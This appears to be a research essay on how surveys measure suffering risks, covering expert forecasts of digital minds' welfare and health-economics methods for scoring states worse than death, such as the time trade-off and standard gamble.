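One of the 24 risks was "AI welfare and rights", which concerns how people treat AI systems that might be sentient, meaning capable of feelings such as pleasure and pain. The experts rated it along with the others, and 48 of them listed it among their areas of knowledge. But Saeri and colleagues left it out of the main figures and moved its ratings to the supplementary material.

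They did so because the rubric had no column for harm to AI systems. Its ten columns cover harm to people, property, institutions or the environment. Experts had instructions to use the civil rights column and adapt it to AI systems where appropriate. This is difficult even for someone convinced that AI systems can suffer. The "severe" level in that column refers to violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions of people, so an expert would have to decide whether a million copies of the same program count as a million victims or one.

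The experts also understood the question in different ways, as their comments show.

- One expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk "is nothing". But if AI systems could suffer, developers might instantly cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming in history.
- Another thought current AI systems very probably had no welfare to protect, but expected people to make harmful decisions because they were confused about the subject. In this expert's view, catastrophic decisions of this kind were reasonably likely in the 2030s, mostly after the survey's five-year period.
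- A third, who was rating which groups were vulnerable, considered only the developers of general-purpose AI vulnerable, because they would be responsible for having created a conscious being.

These respondents were rating harm to AI systems, harm from mistaken beliefs about AI systems, and the burden of responsibility, so an average of their ratings doesn't measure any of the three.

The first expert, who put the chance that AI systems can suffer at 0.0001%, or one in a million, is the most extreme example of the ceiling's effect. With that probability on "catastrophic" and the rest on "negligible", the mean severity would be 1.000004, almost the lowest possible score. But if the outcome were a billion times as bad as the mildest catastrophe on the scale, its expected severity would be 1,000 times that of the mildest catastrophe happening for certain. The expert may not think the outcome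 would be that much worse, but respondents had no way to state how much worse it would be.

Saeri and colleagues were right to leave the AI welfare ratings out of the figures. They warn that the low scores don't mean experts consider AI welfare unimportant, and the same caution applies to high scores. According to the study's summary, all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic mitigations. That total includes AI welfare, and the claim would be easier to interpret if it covered only the other 23 risks.

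The study probably also undercounts harm to animals, which had no column either. To record harm to AI systems or animals, the experts would have needed a scale that could rate the victims' own welfare as good or bad, as in surveys on the welfare of digital minds.

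## Expert forecasts of the welfare of digital minds

Most of the suffering in a suffering-risk scenario could occur in computer systems, because the number of possible victims there has no natural limit. Human populations take decades to double, but a company can copy a program as often as its hardware allows. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin summarize arguments by Shulman and Bostrom that digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans. Electronic circuits are also much faster than neurons, so one digital mind could conceivably live through many lifetimes in a few hours.

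A survey on the welfare of digital minds has to ask how many there will be, how much each can be benefited or harmed (its capacity for welfare), and whether their lives will be good or bad on balance. The last two questions are separate because a trillion contented programs and a trillion miserable ones could have the same capacity for welfare. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey from February and March 2025 that covered all three questions.

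### Sixty-seven experts and a minimum capacity

The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found them mainly through research groups and professional contacts, and say that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds plausible or important. Fifty-two respondents rated their connection to online communities that discuss AI risk and effective altruism, such as LessWrong and the EA Forum, and at least half of them chose the highest point on a seven-point scale.

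*Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, such as feeling pain or seeing a color. It could be an AI system or a simulation of a brain. The questionnaire includes a comprehension check on this definition. An AI doesn't count just because it can do virtually every economically useful task, but an emulation of a human brain with the same experiences as a person does count.

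Respondents also had to ignore any mind whose capacity for welfare is significantly below a typical human's. This meant they didn't have to estimate huge numbers of barely sentient programs, but it also excluded most suffering subroutines, which could matter a great deal for suffering risks. One respondent expected minds below the threshold to become so numerous that their combined capacity for welfare would rival humanity's within a year or two.

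### Whether and when digital minds will exist

| How likely is it that digital minds … | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are possible in principle? | 90% | 86.4% | 16.4 | 66 |
| will ever be created? | 73% | 70.7% | 20.8 | 66 |
| will arrive before AGI? | 27.5% | 30.7% | 24.2 | 64 |

Respondents gave a median probability of 4.5% that the first digital mind would exist by 2025, 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. For 2040, the medians were 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 50% among people in AI research and policy, 35% among the academics and 15% among the forecasters. The forecasters' figure is unreliable because there were only seven of them, but the overall 40% clearly depends on how many people from each group took part.

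These figures already account for the possibility that civilization collapses first. Respondents mentioned catastrophe far more often than any other obstacle, so their estimates would be higher for a future without such a catastrophe.

### Counting in human equivalents

For the questions about how many digital minds there will be and how they will fare, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate of the chance of this was at most 40%. They then estimated how many years it would take for the combined capacity of all digital minds to match that of various numbers of humans.

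| Combined capacity equal to | Median | Mean, without "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

A trillion humans is about 125 times the current population. The means are so high because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or longer. Caviola and Saad counted "never" as 10,000 years when calculating the medians. This doesn't distort the medians, because a median depends only on how many answers lie above and below it.

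The forecast of rapid growth is based on an argument about computing power. If a digital mind needs as much as a human brain, assumed to be 10^15 operations per second, then a trillion of them need 10^27. The computing power used to train AI systems was growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or almost 14-fold together. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes less than three years. Respondents also named things that could slow growth, such as an energy shortage, a lack of demand for such minds, or a government ban. One objection was that assuming digital minds exist by 2040 favors fast growth, since minds created by then are presumably easy to make.

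Measuring digital minds in human equivalents preserves differences in scale that a severity rating loses. A population with the capacity of a trillion humans counts a thousand times as much as one with the capacity of a billion, whereas both could be rated "catastrophic" in the MIT study's item on AI welfare. The questionnaire that used human equivalents stopped at a trillion, but it could have added a quadrillion without a new description of harm.

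The unit also accounts for minds with more than human capacity, which a simple headcount would not. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity. The most common of the 45 answers was zero, and the mean was 23.1%. The report gives the median as 7.5% in the main text and 10% in the appendix. A low median may be misleading. One consideration in the report is that such minds will probably contribute either almost nothing or almost everything, because a few of them could outweigh all the others.

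But the unit works only if one can compare a program's capacity for welfare with a person's, and some respondents doubted that this is possible. Even a human's capacity depends on the limits of happiness and suffering, which nobody knows. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a brain complicates the comparison further, because it has 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year. It counts as 1,000 humans if experienced time matters, but as one if calendar time does. A single number also can't describe a mind that can enjoy itself as much as a human but suffer ten times as much. Caviola and Saad agree that the concept is ambiguous and say it is unclear how best to make it precise.

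The next step is to add up capacities across individuals, which people who think in terms of rights may reject. It can also be unclear what counts as an individual. Caviola and Saad didn't specify this because they found no suitable criterion and thought most answers wouldn't depend on it much. One respondent found it plausible that today's language models have small amounts of experience spread over a great many moments. The total could be large, but if each moment counts as a separate mind, all of these minds might fall below the survey's minimum capacity.

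### Good or bad on balance

Respondents rated the expected total welfare of all digital minds, ten years after the first digital mind, on a scale from 1 ("strongly negative") through 4 ("roughly neutral") to 7 ("strongly positive"). The median of the 52 answers was 5, the mean was 4.4 and the standard deviation was 1.5. About 20% of respondents, or around ten people, chose a negative rating, which doesn't mean that the group assigned a 20% chance to a negative total.

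The optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, perhaps because happy ones are more productive, or that the minds could modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. The pessimists feared that people would treat digital minds as tools, give them monotonous work and train them with something like punishment. The median respondent expected 10% of digital welfare to occur before deployment, and the mean of the 47 answers was 23.1%. A few respondents thought that most of the suffering could occur during training.

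The welfare question needs a different zero point from the capacity question. A pocket calculator presumably has zero capacity for welfare because nothing can benefit or harm it. Welfare itself is zero when good and bad experiences cancel out, and respondents had to decide for themselves when that happens. Suppose two experts both expect digital minds to have a thousand hours of mild contentment for every hour of agony. One may answer 6 and the other 2 because they weigh happiness against suffering differently. Althaus and Gloor call this weighting the normative exchange rate, and the questionnaire didn't ask for it.

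The seven-point scale also repeats the problem of the open-ended top category, this time at both ends. "Strongly negative" could mean a thousand miserable minds or a trillion. The same respondents had just estimated capacity in human equivalents, and they could have estimated welfare that way too.

Suppose a respondent expects a population with the capacity of a trillion humans and scores its welfare on a scale from −1 (the worst lives it could have) to +1 (the best).

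| Outcome | Probability | Welfare score | Human equivalents × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly pleasant lives | 90% | +0.1 | +100 billion |
| The worst possible lives | 10% | −1 | −1,000 billion |

Her expected total is 0.9 × 100 billion − 0.1 × 1,000 billion = −10 billion, so the future is slightly bad in expectation, although it will probably be slightly good. The question is about welfare "in expectation", so her answer should be just below neutral. But the survey's general instructions were to focus on the median scenario, which would make her answer just above neutral.

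A positive total can also contain a great deal of suffering. If 1% of the trillion suffered and the rest flourished, those who suffered would have the capacity of ten billion humans, more than are alive today. Caviola and Saad make a similar point about human history, which may have been good on balance despite many catastrophes. They recommend asking separately about the probability and severity of catastrophes for digital minds.

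Read literally, the wording also leaves out any digital minds that someone created, mistreated and deleted before the 10-year mark, because it covers only those "that exist 10 years after the first one". Sotala and Gloor call such mistreatment mind crime.

### AI researchers and the American public

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, covers a larger and less specialized group. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers (6.2% of those who received an invitation) and 825 US adults. The invitation to researchers mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so they can't have taken part mainly out of interest in digital minds.

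They define a system as having subjective experience if it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. Each respondent gave either probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities. The table shows medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| First AI system with subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults | Answers (researchers / adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it existed in 2024 | 1% (0–10%) | 5% (0–25%) | 265 / 368 |
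| Probability by 2034 | 25% (5–60%) | 30% (6.5–60%) | 265 / 368 |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% (30–95%) | 60% (24–95%) | 265 / 368 |
| Year by which it is 10% likely | 2030 (2027–2050) | 2030 (2027–2046) | 244 / 362 |
| Year by which it is 50% likely | 2050 (2034–2100) | 2050 (2034–2100) | 244 / 362 |
| Year by which it is 90% likely | 2100 (2050–2175) | 2075 (2040–2150) | 239 / 360 |
| Probability that it will never exist | 10% (1–50%) | 25% (3–70%) | 520 / 769 |

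Researchers who were asked for a probability by 2100 gave a median of 70%, while those who were asked when the probability would reach 90% gave 2100. One reason may be that people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". But when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, the date at which the probability reached 50% didn't differ significantly between the two formats.

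Caviola and Saad call these results remarkably similar to their own, which is somewhat reassuring given their selective sample. But the two groups answered different questions. The AI researchers could count any AI system that feels or perceives anything, while the specialists could count only minds with roughly human capacity for welfare. The specialists might well have given higher probabilities under the broader definition, so the two groups may disagree despite their similar figures.

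The larger survey is also less informative about suffering. Its definition would include a system that saw colors but felt no pleasure or pain. Dreksler and colleagues note that people may be more skeptical when the wording emphasizes pleasure and pain, so the 70% is probably too high as an estimate for AI systems that can suffer. They did not ask how many such systems there would be or whether their lives would be good or bad.

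### Forecasts that nobody can check

Both surveys are open to the objection that there is no agreed test for subjective experience. Without one, nobody will be able to check in 2040 whether the specialists' 40% was a good forecast, or select experts by their track record. The respondents shared some of these doubts. In the larger survey, both groups gave a median probability of 60% that humans would be able to tell whether an AI system had subjective experience. A few of Caviola and Saad's respondents suspected that there is no fact of the matter, or that people will one day find the question meaningless.

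Caviola and Saad reply that the numbers are speculative and that the written reasons are more valuable. They argue that asking for a number makes people think harder about their reasons. They also say that the clear patterns in some answers suggest meaningful beliefs rather than random noise. That is probably true, but 67 people who read the same forums could share a belief because they made the same mistake. Caviola and Saad acknowledge this possibility, but point out that people may also become more concerned because they have studied the arguments and found them good. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

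Dreksler and colleagues consider their survey's forecasts more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting technology. They surveyed AI researchers because the public and policymakers may listen to these researchers, but they recommend also surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists, who know more about consciousness.

Caviola and Saad planned to repeat their survey every year, but no 2026 edition appears to have come out. For future rounds, they suggest adding questions that can be answered soon, such as whether the rights of digital minds will become a prominent political issue within two years. This would give respondents a track record in predicting politics, but someone could be good at that and still be wrong about which machines can suffer.

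## How health valuation scores states worse than death

Caviola and Saad's respondents had to decide for themselves where to draw the line between good and bad lives. Health economists have agreed since the early 1970s to score full health as 1 and being dead as 0. A state of illness gets a negative score if people would rather be dead than live in it. The same methods could score a future full of suffering below human extinction, though the scores depend heavily on how the question is designed.

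### One for full health, zero for dead

Health services use these scores to compare treatments. Economists multiply the years a patient spends in a state of health by its score to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at 0.7 make seven QALYs. A treatment that lifts a patient from −0.5 to 1 for a year gains 1.5 QALYs, while a treatment that gives a healthy year to someone who would otherwise have died gains only 1.

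The scores often come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels of severity for each area, giving 3^5 = 243 possible states, and the newer one has five levels, giving 3,125. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these states and estimate the rest with a statistical model. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, report that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, adopted a new set of scores on 27 August 2026. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) describes the 1,200 interviews on which these scores are based. The worst state, with the most severe problems in all five areas, scores −0.567.

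Early versions of the scale stopped at zero. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, trace the scale to a 1970 index that defined death as a complete loss of function, so no state could score lower. In 1972, the health economist George Torrance and his colleagues suggested negative scores for fates worse than death, "if they exist". They also said their choice of zero for the dead state was arbitrary.

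Many people judge some health states to be worse than death. Patrick, Starks and colleagues (1994), in *Measuring Preferences for Health States Worse than Death*, questioned healthy adults and nursing home residents. Most considered severe constant pain better than death, but respondents more often rated dementia and coma as equal to death or worse. In a later experiment, reported in *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, 54% of the people who valued states by trading years of life rated at least one state worse than dead.

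Whether people rate a state as worse than death also depends on the task. In *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead* (Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009), 109 members of the public ranked ten health states, full health and being dead. Nearly everyone put being dead last. When the same people then traded years of life, many of their answers implied that some states were worse than being dead. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the ranking may be a gut reaction, or that people arrange the cards in the order of events, with illness first and death at the end. An AI survey that only asked experts to rank extinction among other outcomes could have the same problem.

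### Trading years for health

In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period of illness. If someone is indifferent between six healthy years and ten years of illness, the ten years are worth six healthy ones, so each scores 0.6. In general, *x* healthy years imply a score of *x*/10.

This task can't produce a negative score because nobody can choose fewer than zero healthy years. Researchers therefore switched to another task for states that a respondent considered worse than dead. The best-known version comes from a British study in the 1990s, Measurement and Valuation of Health. Respondents choose between immediate death and a life that consists of 10 − *x* years in the state followed by *x* years in full health. The interviewer varies *x* until they are indifferent. Immediate death is worth 0, so the other life must be worth 0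 too. If *v* is the score for the state, then

(10 − *x*) × *v* + *x* × 1 = 0, and therefore *v* = −*x*/(10 − *x*).

Someone who would need four healthy years to make up for six bad ones gives the state a score of −4/6, or about −0.67.

Respondents in the British study could trade in steps of three months, so the highest possible *x* below 10 was 9.75. A person who gave this answer would accept three months in the state only if 9¾ healthy years followed. The score is −9.75/0.25 = −39. The lowest possible score therefore depended on a seemingly minor decision about the size of the steps. As Devlin and colleagues point out, the lowest score would have been −9 with steps of a year and −119 with steps of a month.

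The steps also change the score by very unequal amounts. Raising *x* from 4 to 5 lowers it by a third of a point, while raising *x* from 9 to 9.75 lowers it by 30 points. In the task for states better than dead, each year always changes the score by 0.1. *Time to tweak the TTO* notes that the scores from the two tasks may therefore not belong on the same scale.

### Why −39 became −1

A few extreme answers can dominate an average. Suppose nine people give a state 0.5 and one person gives it −39. The mean is −3.45, so the group appears to consider the state far worse than death, although nine of the ten would rather live in it than die.

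To deal with this, researchers rescaled the negative scores so that the lowest was at or near −1. The table shows how three methods change the same answers. The first divides each negative score *v* by 1 − *v*, which equals −*x*/10. The second, a linear method, divides every negative score by 39. The third, truncation, replaces any score below −1 with −1.

| Healthy years needed (*x*) | Original score | *v*/(1 − *v*) | Divided by 39 | Truncated |
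|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.02 | −0.67 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.03 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −0.90 | −0.23 | −1 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 | −1 |

*Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* used *v*/(1 − *v*) for its main results because most earlier studies had done so. This method raises the mean in the example from −3.45 to 0.35, so the state scores as better than dead.

*The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death* (Lamers, 2007) compares several methods and concludes that the choice between them is arbitrary and affects the resulting scores. It recommends considering medians instead. The median in the example is 0.5 with or without rescaling, but it would also be 0.5 if the tenth person had answered −0.1. A median therefore discards the information about severity that a survey on suffering risks would need to collect.

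Other statistical choices matter as much. In the British study, 32 of the 42 states that respondents valued had negative means before rescaling, but only about a third of all 243 states have negative published scores. *Revisiting United States valuation of EQ-5D states* (2011) applied three models to American valuations and found 203, 42 or 3 states worse than dead, depending on the model. It dismissed the figure of 203 as implausible.

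Defenders of rescaling can say the same about −39. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* reports that researchers transformed such scores because they didn't look credible, but it calls the usual transformation "rather arbitrary" and the results dubious. Devlin and colleagues, citing Patrick and colleagues, object that rescaled scores are no longer on the same scale as positive ones. For example, a treatment that lifts a patient from −9 to −1 for a year gains 8 QALYs on the original scale, but only 0.4 by the first method in the table, which rescales those scores to −0.9 and −0.5.

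They also see no theoretical reason for a lower limit of −1. Someone who lives to 50 in full health and then dies has 50 QALYs, and someone who lives to 53 in full health and then spends a final year at −3 has the same total. A person might well regard these lives as equally good if the final year involved torture.

The task exaggerates small differences between answers near its limit, so −39 is a poor measurement, though the state it describes could still be that bad. Before rescaling, the lowest score in the table is more than 58 times as far below zero as the highest, and afterwards it is 2.4 times as far. This compression may be tolerable for common illnesses, but it would make the survey pointless for a future that might be a thousand times as bad as extinction.

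### Ten healthy years to give away

The lead-time method puts a period of full health before the illness, so that respondents have more years to trade. They choose between *t* years in full health and a life with 10 years in full health followed by 10 years in the state. At the point of indifference,

*t* = 10 + 10 × *v*, and therefore *v* = (*t* − 10)/10.

Suppose a person considers 13 healthy years equivalent to ten healthy years followed by ten years of illness. The illness then scores 0.3. If the person considers four healthy years equivalent, they would give up six of the original ten to avoid the illness, and it scores −0.6. Each healthy year changes the score by 0.1, whether the score is positive or negative. The calculation assumes that ten years of illness are equally bad whether or not ten healthy years come first.

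The score can't fall below −1, because at that point *t* is 0 and the respondent has no years left to give up. Because the question itself sets this limit, researchers no longer have to rescale the answers, but they still can't measure differences below −1.

Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, report that lead time lowered scores in pilot studies even for states better than dead, and that longer lead times lowered them more. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* adds that respondents found the task difficult and gave inconsistent answers. Most EQ-5D studies now use a composite method, with the ordinary task for states better than dead and lead time only for worse ones. This brings back a separate task for states worse than dead, which Devlin and colleagues had hoped to avoid, partly because few scores in the older studies lay close to zero. They suspected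 that once people had declared a state worse than dead, this disturbing thought made them rate it much worse.

In their own study, Devlin and colleagues allowed 15 years of lead time for ten years of illness, so the lowest score was −1.5. For the worst state, 16 of the 109 respondents (15%) used up all 15 years. At least one person did so for nine of the ten states. Interviewers then asked these people whether they would still prefer immediate death to 20 healthy years followed by five years in the state. Those who said yes were given −4, the score for someone indifferent between the two options, so their real scores could be lower.

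More recent studies also find answers at the limit. In *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, which values states from the youth version of the EQ-5D, 86 of the 334 negative scores, about a quarter, were exactly −1.

Statisticians can treat these answers as "−1 or lower" and use a Tobit model to estimate how much lower they would have been. In Hong Kong, this lowered the average for the worst state only from −0.232 to −0.258. The new British scores also come from a Tobit model. The model assumes that the missing scores follow a bell curve like the rest, so it can't detect a small group of people who would have answered −39.

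Researchers could lower the limit by shortening the illness, because the limit is the negative of the lead time divided by the duration of the illness. Devlin and colleagues suggest five healthy years and one year of illness, which allows scores down to −5. With ten healthy years and a single day in the state, the limit would be about −3,650. But the result applies to longer periods only if every day in the state is equally bad. Attema and colleagues discuss states that people would tolerate for a short time but not for a long one. Someone might accept a day of torture in exchange for a healthy year, yet prefer death to a decade of torture. A score based on one day would therefore probably understate how bad centuries of suffering would be.

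### Quantities or cries of protest

Devlin and colleagues suggest that some respondents who use up their lead time may only be signalling that the state is very bad, not that it is at least as bad as the lowest score. If so, more lead time wouldn't help, because these people would give up 50 years as readily as 15, and the score would depend on how many years the researchers offered.

Sampson and colleagues cite evidence that differences between negative scores aren't meaningful. In some studies, the average negative score hardly changes as the state gets worse, as one would expect if people were only protesting. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022) offer another explanation in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation in negative composite time trade-off values*. People start to prefer death at different levels of severity, so the average for a worse state includes people whose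 scores have only just fallen below zero.

Suppose Ann gives a bad state −0.3 and a worse one −0.5, while Ben gives them 0.2 and −0.1. Both rate the second state lower. But the average of the negative scores is −0.3 for both states, because it includes only Ann's score for the first state but both scores for the second. Researchers who want to know whether people respond to severity should therefore compare each person's scores across states, not the averages of the negative scores.

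Misunderstanding is a simpler problem. Sampson and colleagues mention a study in which more than 40% of respondents hadn't realized that a ten-year task implied a shorter life than they would otherwise expect. When people's answers imply that a state is worse than dead, Devlin and colleagues suggest asking them whether they agree. The study behind the new British scores did something similar, letting participants point out answers they would reconsider and excluding those answers.

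### A gamble between extinction and a bad future

The standard gamble uses probabilities instead of years. *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement Among Patients with Chronic Wounds* describes the usual form, in which a patient chooses between a chronic illness and a treatment that either restores full health or kills immediately. If the patient is indifferent when the treatment has an 80% chance of success, the illness scores 0.8. For a state worse than death, the patient instead chooses between certain death and a gamble that leads to either full health or that state.

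The following version for suffering risks is an illustration, not a question from an existing survey. Extinction scores 0 and a good future scores 1. Respondents choose between two options:

- Humanity dies out painlessly, and nobody suffers afterwards.
- There is a probability *p* of a future full of suffering. Otherwise, the future is good.

The survey varies *p* until a respondent is indifferent. If *v* is the score for the bad future, then

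*p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 0, and therefore *v* = −(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Highest chance of the bad future the respondent would accept | Score for the bad future | How many times as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 2 |
| 10% | −9 | 10 |
| 1% | −99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | −999 | 1,000 |

The last column again measures badness as the shortfall from a good future, with extinction set to 1. The bad future then has a badness of 1 − *v*, which equals 1/*p*. An expert who would accept at most a 1% chance of the bad future therefore considers it 100 times as bad as extinction. Classical utilitarians, who arrived at a factor of 2 for futures of equal size, would accept a chance of up to 50%.

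So the gamble can measure the factor that a rating from "good" to "extremely bad" leaves out, and respondents don't have to say how likely a suffering risk is. But the formula has the same weakness as the older time trade-off, in that small differences between answers near the limit change the score enormously. A *p* of 2.5% gives −39, just like an *x* of 9.75. Since people judge very small probabilities poorly, a respondent may not distinguish between a chance of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 10,000, though the first gives −999 and the second −9,999. The lowest probability on offer also determines the lowest score, so a survey that stops at 0.1% records everyone who would go lower as −999.

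Torrance and his colleagues developed the time trade-off because people struggled with the probabilities in the standard gamble. A survey on AI outcomes could make the same switch by asking how many good years would have to follow one year of a suffering-filled world for the whole period to be no worse than immediate extinction. Someone who answers 999 gives the bad year a score of −999 without having to think about a probability of 0.1%.

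Time also complicates valuation, because people may care less about distant years or prefer that things end well. Devlin and colleagues tried to measure these preferences with four questions about when a headache would occur and how long it would last, but 68 of their respondents gave inconsistent answers. Comparing a year of global torment with a thousand years of prosperity is unlikely to be easier.

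### An uncomfortable consistency check

Researchers could compare a respondent's gamble with her forecast. Suppose she is indifferent between extinction and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of a future full of suffering and a 99.9% chance of a good one. If extinction scores 0 and a good future scores 1, the future full of suffering scores −999. Suppose she also gives the real future a 0.5% chance of being full of suffering and a 99.5% chance of being good. Her answers then imply a score for the real future of 0.005 × (−999) + 0.995 × 1 = −4, which is worse than extinction.

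She may not accept this. If she revises her answer to the gamble, she probably gave the original −999 more as a protest than as a measurement. If she revises her forecast, she may have exaggerated the risk. She may also stand by both numbers and still object to extinction because bringing it about would violate the rights of everyone alive. A score measures only how she values the outcomes, not what she thinks people are permitted to do to bring them about.

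Some people reject any option in which everyone dies. They would choose the gamble even with a 99% chance of the bad future, which gives that future a score of about −0.01, barely worse than extinction. They may still consider it horrific. Similarly, some respondents in health surveys prefer any life to death, for religious or other reasons. Sampson and colleagues report that attitudes to euthanasia explain part of the variation in scores.

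Health researchers often exclude answers of this kind. Sampson and colleagues cite a review of 66 valuation studies, 36 of which excluded responses because of how they related to death. Excluding these answers makes the remaining numbers tidier, but a survey of AI experts that does so should report how many people refused and why. If 30% of the experts declined to choose, the average score among the other 70% wouldn't represent the field.

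In the gamble, people also decide for everyone, whereas in the time trade-off they decide about their own lives. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organization, warns that these are different questions. Many people put quality of life ahead of a longer life when they consider end-of-life care from society's perspective. Yet the new scores come from questions about respondents' own health and may favor treatments that extend life. Someone who would risk torture for a chance to live may refuse to take the same risk for others. So the success of trade-off questions in health research isn't strong evidence that they would work for humanity's future.

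### No acceptable probability

People who believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would reject the gamble at every probability above zero. The formula has no value at *p* = 0, because it would require dividing by zero. The method depends on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. One of its usual axioms is that people will accept a small enough chance of a terrible outcome in exchange for a good enough one. These respondents reject that axiom, so it would be a mistake to treat their answer as a very large negative number.

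A survey could give respondents a box for "I wouldn't accept any chance, however small". Researchers would report the share who ticked it separately from the scores, because a single infinite score would make the average infinite. They would also need a follow-up question to identify anyone who ticked it because one in a trillion seems the same as zero, or because a firm refusal sounds more principled than a number. The consistency check is useful here too, because anyone who means the answer literally, and judges outcomes only by their value, should prefer extinction to a wonderful future with a one-in-a-trillion risk of vast suffering.

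### Whether extinction is neutral

Giving extinction a score of 0 doesn't mean it is neutral. Sampson and colleagues explain that such a scale needs two fixed points and that the choice of points is arbitrary. A scale that set extinction at 20 and a good future at 120 would represent the same preferences.

The choice matters when researchers compare respondents, because people differ on how much better a good future would be than extinction. Suppose two experts agree that a suffering-filled future is 1,000 units worse than extinction. The first thinks a good future would be 1,000 units better than extinction, since it would contain countless happy lives. The second sees no value in creating happy people and thinks a good future would be only one unit better.

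| | Bad future compared with extinction | Good future compared with extinction | Indifferent at | Score for the bad future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | −1,000 | +1,000 | 50% | −1 |
| Second expert | −1,000 | +1 | about 0.1% | −1,000 |

The second expert's score is 1,000 times as low, although the two disagree only about the good future. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the second expert is far more worried about suffering. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* raises a similar concern about health scores, since zero may not mean the same thing to everyone. With the gamble, the 1 is as much of a problem as the 0, because people may also mean different things by it.

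The scale doesn't work for respondents who think even a good future would contain enough suffering to make it worse than extinction. For them, both results of the gamble are worse than the certain option, so they would choose extinction whatever the probability of extreme suffering, even zero. They would end up in the same box as people who accept no chance of extreme suffering, though they hold a different view. Distinguishing the two groups would require first asking respondents whether the good future is better than extinction.

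Sampson and colleagues would rather remove death from health valuation. They argue in *Drop Dead* and *Is anchoring at ‘dead’ a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?* (2024) that calculating gains in QALYs doesn't require people to compare illness with being dead. Their possible replacements for death as the zero point include unconsciousness and sleep. A survey about suffering risks can't avoid comparing them with extinction, because it is meant to measure that comparison.

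The survey can still borrow health valuation's distinction between death as an event and being dead as a state. A respondent may consider a lifeless universe neutral but the deaths of eight billion people a catastrophe. If the survey set the score of a universe that had never contained life at 0, it could ask about extinction and a suffering-filled future separately. A respondent who scored extinction at −0.1 and the suffering-filled future at −100 would show that she considers both bad, and how much worse she considers the second.

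## Open-ended magnitude scales and forced comparisons

Trade-off questions can show how many times worse than extinction a respondent considers a future, but they require her to think through gambles or long stretches of good and bad years. Psychologists who study the senses often ask for such ratios directly. In magnitude estimation, which S. S. Stevens developed in the 1950s, an experimenter plays a tone, calls its loudness 10 (the reference value, or modulus) and asks people to rate other tones in proportion. A tone that seems twice as loud gets 20, one that seems half as loud gets 5, and the scale has no upper limit.

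An AI survey could set the badness of human extinction at 1 and ask respondents to rate other outcomes in proportion. They could then enter 1,000 or a million as easily as 2, so the scale would not group the worst outcomes together in a top category. However, respondents may not all mean the same thing by the same number.

### Whose worst imaginable?

Some scales end at "worst imaginable", which seems to avoid a ceiling but means different things to different people, as does "worst possible life" in life ratings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*, women who have given birth generally have a higher "worst imaginable pain" than men. If one of these women and a man both rate a broken arm at 5 out of 10, hers may hurt more.

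Linda Bartoshuk, a psychologist who studies taste, found a way to detect such differences. Bartoshuk's *Comparing Sensory Experience Across Individuals* (2000) describes "supertasters", people who experience tastes particularly intensely. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*, supertasters and other people all rated the sweetness of Coke slightly above medium on a scale that ended at maximum sweetness. Bartoshuk then had them adjust a tone until it was as loud as the Coke was sweet. Supertasters set it to 90 decibels and normal tasters to 80. An increase of ten decibels doubles the loudness, so the Coke was about twice as sweet to the supertasters, although the ratings had shown no difference.

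This inference holds only if both groups hear equally well on average, which is plausible because hearing has little to do with taste. *Differences in Our Sensory Worlds* points out more generally that a word like "strong" doesn't mean the same intensity to everyone, so comparisons that assume it does can hide real differences between groups.

Matching tastes to tones takes time and equipment, so Bartoshuk and her colleagues developed the general labeled magnitude scale, a line from 0 to 100 with "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind" at the top. "Moderate" is at about 17 and "very strong" only a little above 50, which leaves almost half the line for extreme sensations. *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* reports a test in which 100 people rated tastes and tones both on this scale and by matching. The two methods gave similar results.

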